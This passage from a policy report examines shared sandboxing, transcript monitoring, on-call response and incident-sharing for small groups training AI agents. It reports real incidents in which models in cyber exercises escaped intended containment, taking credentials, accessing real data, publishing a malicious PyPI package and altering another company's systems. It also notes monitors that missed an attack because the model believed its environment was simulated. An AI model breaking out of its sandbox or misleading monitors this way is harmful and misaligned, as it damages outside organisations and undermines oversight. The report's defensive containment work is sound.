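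The Playbook supplies designs and some code, but the group still has to build and run everything. Shared tools can still save a lot of time. Apollo Research dropped its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo specializes in testing models, so a doctoral student would probably take longer to learn Inspect and save less time.

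### What training would add

AISI built Inspect for evaluation, in which a fixed model attempts each task and researchers read the scores. Training works differently, even when the number of episodes is similar. Sandboxes start in bursts, expensive GPUs sit idle until the slowest episode finishes, and the model changes every few minutes or hours. Training also requires the exact tokens the model wrote and their probabilities, which evaluators have little reason to keep.

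InfiX AI's engineers had to add a good deal to Harbor and E2B. *InfiX-V1* describes software that adds and removes sandboxes as demand changes and keeps copies of task images on each machine. The software can also pause an unfinished episode and its time limit, then resume both after the model has been updated. A separate hub carries messages between the GPUs and the sandboxes, which are on different networks. In stress tests with large messages, storing each request in full before forwarding it cut failed deliveries to zero.

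A small group won't need all of this for 20,000 episodes. It should probably start with a training framework that already supports sandboxes and follow AISI's advice on isolation, because connecting Inspect to a trainer would be a separate project.

### Renting sandboxes

Commercial hosts such as E2B, Modal and Daytona run sandboxes so that the group doesn't need its own sandbox servers. PyPI's *Inspect Sandboxes* describes a package that connects Inspect to Modal or Daytona. The user needs an account with the host but no cluster or local copy of Docker. With Modal, each task gets a new sandbox, which closes when the task ends.

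The host maintains the machines and keeps customers apart. The customer still has to close the network, keep personal keys out and control who can send commands to the sandbox, as the open Modal sandbox in the July attack showed. A smaller problem is that the Inspect package can't run several linked containers on Modal, so a group that keeps its firewall in a separate container, as LEGO-RL does, would need the host's own network controls.

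The host usually charges the group for the time its sandboxes are open. Suppose 20,000 episodes last half an hour each and a sandbox costs an illustrative $0.10 an hour. The bill is $1,000, or about 12% of the $8,100 that the example group spends on GPUs. If the sandboxes are idle as much as Amazon's were, and the host charges for idle time, $740–910 of the bill is for idle time. Renting still makes sense for a single project, since building the sandboxes takes an estimated 16 hours of work. A group that trains agents all year would probably do better to build its own.

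### National computing programmes

Taxpayer-funded programmes already give researchers computing time they could not otherwise afford, though researchers have to apply and wait for it. The American NAIRR pilot has offered time on government-funded machines and credits from cloud companies since 2024. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers, and the EU's AI Factories give startups and academics access to EU supercomputers.

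It isn't clear whether any of these programmes offers a hardened environment for training agents. Supercomputers generally have the same drawbacks as a university cluster. Research clouds are more promising. Jetstream2, a federally funded cloud run by Indiana University, gives researchers virtual machines that they control, so a group could put its sandboxes there and keep the model elsewhere. The group would still have to set up the protection itself.

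Central IT departments are only starting to deal with agents. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes its approach as provisional and one of several being tested.

The best template may be the secure data environments in which many medical researchers analyse patient records. These block outgoing traffic so that nobody can remove the records, and often supply software from an internal mirror. An agent in training needs almost the same arrangement, to protect outsiders from the agent. Few of these environments have many GPUs, but an agent's sandboxes don't need them.

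| Option | What it supplies | What the group still has to do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect with Docker or Podman | Containers on one machine | Check the network rules and connect the trainer | The group, for its machine |
| Inspect with Kubernetes | Containers across a cluster | The same, and run the cluster | The group, for the cluster |
| Inspect with Proxmox | Full virtual machines | The same, and run its own server | The group, for the server |
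| Engineering Playbook | Designs, advice and some code | Build and run the system | British taxpayers, for the guide |
| E2B, Modal or Daytona | Sandboxes on maintained machines | Close the network and protect its keys | The group, by use |
| National computing | GPUs and sometimes virtual machines | Probably most of the protection | Taxpayers |

### One mistake, three frontier labs

A small group might trust its sandboxes to a specialist such as Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. Irregular's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery.

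Irregular builds capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open.

For one exercise, Irregular's engineers invented a company whose name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, but a few models targeted the real site anyway. Claude took credentials from the site's systems and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also exploited a real site with the fictional company's name. Two labs' models may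 therefore have attacked the same small organisation, though neither model was meant to be online.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), attributed this to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed the company's internal systems.

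Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic describes three. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In another, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company. Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point because it details each exercise, and it suggests a fault in the shared set-up as well as an unlucky name.

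Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months. After identifying the first three incidents on 24 July, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Labs with separate suppliers might not have known about the incidents until they read about them.

Using a specialist doesn't remove the customer's responsibility. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, even though Irregular had made the configuration error. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

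A shared host can reduce the average number of groups that make a containment mistake, but it can also make it more likely that many groups are affected at once. Suppose 50 groups set up their own networks and each has a 10% chance of leaving the internet open. On average, five groups will do so, and the chance that half of them will is practically zero. If all 50 instead use a host with a 2% chance of making the same mistake, the average falls to one group, but there is a 2% chance that the mistake affects all 50.

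The groups can keep most of the benefit by testing the connection themselves. If each test misses an open connection one time in ten, the chance that a given group trains with an undetected one is

$$0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. At least one of the 50 would also almost certainly notice the host's mistake and could warn the others. This works only if the tests are independent. If every group runs a script that the host wrote, they could all miss the same thing.

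Even AISI, whose toolkit many of these groups would use, had an incident that led it to pause its riskiest tests. AISI's *Incident Report* traces it to 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. OpenAI adds that its model used a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public. A host with many customers therefore has to keep their agents off the internet and prevent them from finding what other agents leave behind.

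### Pooled transcript monitoring

No service seems to monitor training transcripts for many small groups at once, although most of the necessary tools are available. In the autumn, AISI added Transect, an open-source program that it says helps people follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how one large organisation does this kind of monitoring. Its first review covered 141,006 runs, but the AI-assisted search for relevant transcripts missed some, including the January case. Anthropic found that case while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which is a fairly good reason to involve outsiders. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious.

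The first stage cut the reading by 98%. If it did the same for a university run of 128,000 episodes, a model would have to read about 2,450 transcripts. At 90,900 tokens per transcript and $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $220, compared with $11,600 for all 128,000. The saving would be smaller for agents that are allowed to install packages, because many of their transcripts would contain web addresses and so need reading.

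Any group could copy this method alone, so the better reason to pool data is that serious incidents are rare. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a group with 20,000 episodes would expect fewer than two, too few to tell whether its monitor works. Fifty such groups might have as many as 100 incidents between them.

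A pooled monitor would also give every group the same blind spots. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed the PyPI attack. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated that conclusion as true. A pooled service should therefore use at least two methods, one of which checks only the model's actions, not its explanations.

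Trust is a harder problem, because transcripts reveal unpublished research and may contain passwords or personal data. A European university would need a legal basis for sending personal data to an American service, and DeepSeek is unlikely to send its training records to a British government institute.

The service could avoid much of this by distributing its scanners instead of collecting transcripts. Each group would run the scanners on its own machines and send back only totals and any examples it was willing to share. The groups would pay for the computing, so a funder would need to support only a small team to improve the scanners. But a busy group could neglect to run them.

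### A shared night shift

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five full-time staff, after allowing for holidays and illness. At an illustrative $150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $750,000 a year. Each group would pay $15,000 a year if 50 groups shared the cost, nearly twice the GPU bill for the example run, or $1,500 if 500 did.

Extending an existing team would be cheaper than creating a new one. OmniSOC, based at Indiana University, watches the networks of several American universities, and the nonprofit Jisc runs a security response team for Britain's academic network. The universities already trust these teams, but either would need to know which machines run agents, what traffic is normal and whom to call.

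AISI's incident gives some evidence of what such a team can do. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. But the evaluation had started on 25 July, so the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. An outside team would probably be slower, because AISI's staff were dealing with their own systems.

The team could handle only alarms that are rarely false. If each of 500 groups had one network alarm a month, the person on duty would get about 17 a day, which is manageable. Transcript monitors that produce 128 false alerts per run would overwhelm the team.

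The main obstacle is the team's lack of authority to pause runs. It won't stop much if it can only phone a student who may be asleep, so each group would have to agree in advance that the team may pause a run without asking. The team's access should only let it pause runs, because an account with wider powers at 100 universities would be very attractive to an intruder.

Teams in different time zones could cover for one another, so fewer people would have to work nights. But staff in one country would then be stopping computers and looking at logs in another. It is simpler to start with national teams, even if they cost more.

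### A confidential incident exchange

Aviation has the best-known system for sharing reports of near misses, and a preventable crash led to it. In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

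The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing anything. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

A system for AI agents would struggle to copy two of these features. The first is anonymity, because receiving only a few dozen reports a year would make it hard to hide who sent each one. Anyone in the field could work out who sent a report about a 209-billion-parameter model trained on E2B sandboxes. The exchange would have to publish the faulty setting and leave out almost everything about the model.

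The second is the waiver. Most small labs have no AI regulator to fear and worry more about lawsuits, embarrassment and losing their computing accounts. A cluster operator could at least promise not to suspend a group that promptly reports an accident. An exchange couldn't protect a lab from a victim's lawsuit without legislation, and a lab that reported confidentially would still need to warn the victim directly.

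Cybersecurity's information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are a closer fit. Each centre passes warnings among member organisations in one industry. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC with CAISI and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, a CISA official described the plan as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

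The industry may not need a new information-sharing centre. IT-ISAC argues for using existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, though it has an interest in the question because it is one of them. Universities already have REN-ISAC, which serves research and education networks, and CISA (2025) has published a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security. But these arrangements mostly handle reports from victims of outside attacks, and a lab that reports its own agent may be admitting fault.

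A shared service can also lose its funding. The ISAC for American state and local governments lost its federal support in 2025 and began charging members. University groups are unlikely to pay a separate fee to report their own mistakes, so a funder or the universities would have to cover the cost.

An exchange limited to one country would miss much of the field. The most natural international link is the network of government AI institutes that met in Seoul in July. Its ten members include the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, where many of the leading open-weight developers are based, is not a member. Chinese labs could still read and use published warnings about faulty settings, even if they never sent any.

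Irregular wants companies to agree, before the next incident, on how to share transcripts, because negotiating during one takes too long. A small group could begin with much less, because a useful report needs only the name and version of the software, the setting that failed, what the agent reached, and how the group noticed and fixed it. REN-ISAC could accept reports like that without waiting for the AI-ISAC.
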